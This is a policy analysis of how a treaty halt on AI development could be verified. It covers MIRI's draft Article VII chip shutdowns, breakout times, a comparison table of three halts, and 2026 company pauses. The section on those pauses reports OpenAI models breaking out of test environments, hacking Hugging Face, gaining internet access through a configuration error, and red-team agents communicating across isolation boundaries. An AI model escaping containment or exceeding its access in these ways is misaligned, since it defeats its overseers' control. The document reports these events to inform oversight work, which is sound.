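Article VII of MIRI's draft treaty requires inspectors to verify how declared clusters use their chips. Under its third paragraph, the operator must power AI hardware off if the agreement's technical body judges that current methods give too little assurance that the hardware is not doing prohibited work. Continued checks, by inspectors or another method the body approves, must then confirm that it stays off. The technical body can require a shutdown without showing that anyone broke the rules.

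Scher and colleagues think this may be necessary while monitoring technology is immature. They expect inspectors would have to either stay on site continuously or keep the chips off until better technology is ready, because current methods of remote monitoring probably have security flaws. They consider two to five years the most relevant estimate for secure on-chip mechanisms, and hope retrofitting existing chips would take one to two years.

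How many chips would have to be switched off depends on what counts as sufficient assurance, which the draft leaves to the technical body. Nobody has yet demonstrated a method that accounts for 99.97 per cent of a large cluster's work, so a strict reading could require most large data centres to switch off on the first day, while a lenient reading might never require it. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could probably keep its own chips running. Ordinary inference is not prohibited, so the paragraph would not apply merely because longer reasoning had made a model more capable.

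Scher and colleagues considered a more drastic alternative, in which states would destroy existing chips or stop making new ones. This would lengthen the "breakout time", the time a state that abandoned the agreement would need to build a superintelligence. They think that without existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more just to build the infrastructure. They rejected the idea because they believe monitoring is feasible and doubt that the extra time is worth losing all use of AI chips. Switching chips off would add much less breakout time than destroying them, because a state that expelled the inspectors could turn 10,000 H100s back on and reach 10^23 FLOP in under three hours.

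### What a shutdown removes, leaves and costs

A shutdown closes the whole gap for declared chips. A chip without power cannot generate rollouts, update weights, produce training data for a student model or run longer inference, so inspectors no longer have to tell these activities apart. They can seal the power supply and point cameras at it. Nuclear inspectors already use more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

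A limit of zero is easy to verify when the chips must be switched off, because no permitted work is running and any current through them is suspicious. At 0.8 picojoules per operation, the lowest figure that Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured on A100 chips, 10^23 FLOP takes about 22,000 kilowatt-hours, or a steady 2.5 kilowatts over a year. A building meter might not distinguish that from lights and pumps, but a sensor on each rack's supply cable should. A freeze on training also sets the limit at zero, but a breach could be hidden among the enormous amount of computing that remains legal.

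A shutdown would cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. The draft also permits groups of up to 16 chips outside declared facilities. Stored model weights would remain, and a few chips are enough to run them. People with small or hidden clusters could therefore keep using AI after everyone else lost access, although they could not run thousands of copies at once.

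Switching off the chips would end all present use of AI on them, which is why Barnett treats powering off while rival inspectors watch as a last resort. It would also stop experiments on AI safety, although MIRI wants a halt partly to give that research more time. Countries would have one less reason to join the agreement, because Article VII lets members keep using their chips if they accept supervision.

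Where monitoring works, it sacrifices much less compute than switching off the chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. A treaty inspector would look for different things, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much compute verification might need.

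### The three halts compared

The table uses the limits in MIRI's draft for the halt on large training, and assumes no extra rules on research for a freeze or a shutdown. "Closed" in the last column refers to declared chips.

| Source of the gap | Halt on large training | Freeze on all training | Chip shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Narrowed: the cap stops the largest runs but permits one like R1-Zero's | Narrowed: every run is illegal, but inspectors could miss small ones | Closed: no rollouts or updates. Sixteen undeclared H100s would need at least nine months to repeat R1-Zero's run |
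| Fine-tuning | Inherited: many useful runs are too small to need approval | Narrowed: illegal at any size, but small runs are almost invisible | Narrowed: impossible on declared chips, but a small undeclared group is enough |
| Distillation | Inherited: the teacher's training does not count and the student's run is small | Narrowed: nobody may train a student, but teachers can still write data | Narrowed: declared teachers stop writing, but saved datasets remain usable |
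| Longer reasoning | Inherited: no limit on inference | Inherited: reasoning changes no weights | Closed: no inference. Small undeclared groups can still run open models |
| Scaffolds and tools | Inherited: existing designs stay legal, though research rules may slow new ones | Inherited: new software changes no weights | Closed: no model to connect them to, except on undeclared chips |

A freeze on all training improves on a halt to large training runs mainly because it also bans the small runs used for fine-tuning and distillation. It adds no limits on longer reasoning or scaffolds. Only switching off the chips would affect those, and that would give up the benefits of AI along with the risks.

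### What companies stopped in 2026

Several company pauses in 2026 give some idea of what developers thought a pause had to cover. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first paused inference by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued so that the company could check its safeguards, though a freeze on all training would have forbidden those runs.

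OpenAI restarted its research by reviewing each workload individually to decide whether it was safe. It acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training and inference run with tools. Inspectors from a rival state would know less about these systems than OpenAI did, so they would probably take longer to do the same review.

The September pause was wider. OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool-using inference on its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026). That page is an AI-written news summary, but OpenAI's later statement supports most of it. The company resumed both RL training and "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October, according to its statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier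 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own defences. Some escaped from their restricted environments and found ways to communicate across boundaries meant to isolate them. A treaty that relied on network limits to separate groups of chips would therefore do better to enforce those limits with hardware than with software.

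In August, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. In November it delayed pretraining instead. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will not start pretraining its next model until at least January. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei says the delay is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

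Anthropic also introduced a rule that, for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model to make later ones more capable. UNN notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The rule is meant to restrain capability gains from inference, which neither a training limit nor a freeze would do. But it exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

These decisions are only indirect evidence about a treaty. OpenAI stopped inference because its agents might escape while they were acting, not because longer reasoning made them more capable. Its pauses do show that a company can't make RL safe by controlling weight updates alone, since the model acts during the rollouts, before any update. None of the pauses covered all of a company's training and inference or tested whether outsiders could confirm a halt.

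Outsiders had little means of checking these claims. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for the original November date and the delay. It accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

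Amodei opposes a full halt, even though his company is delaying training of its latest model. In a passage quoted by KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, instead wants to pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international deal such as MIRI's. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

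Their disagreement depends partly on verification, since a state that could confirm a rival's halt would have less reason to fear falling behind. Amodei wants the law to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. These evaluators could confirm when a pretraining run began or whether a company had really waited 14 days, but only at companies that had to admit them.
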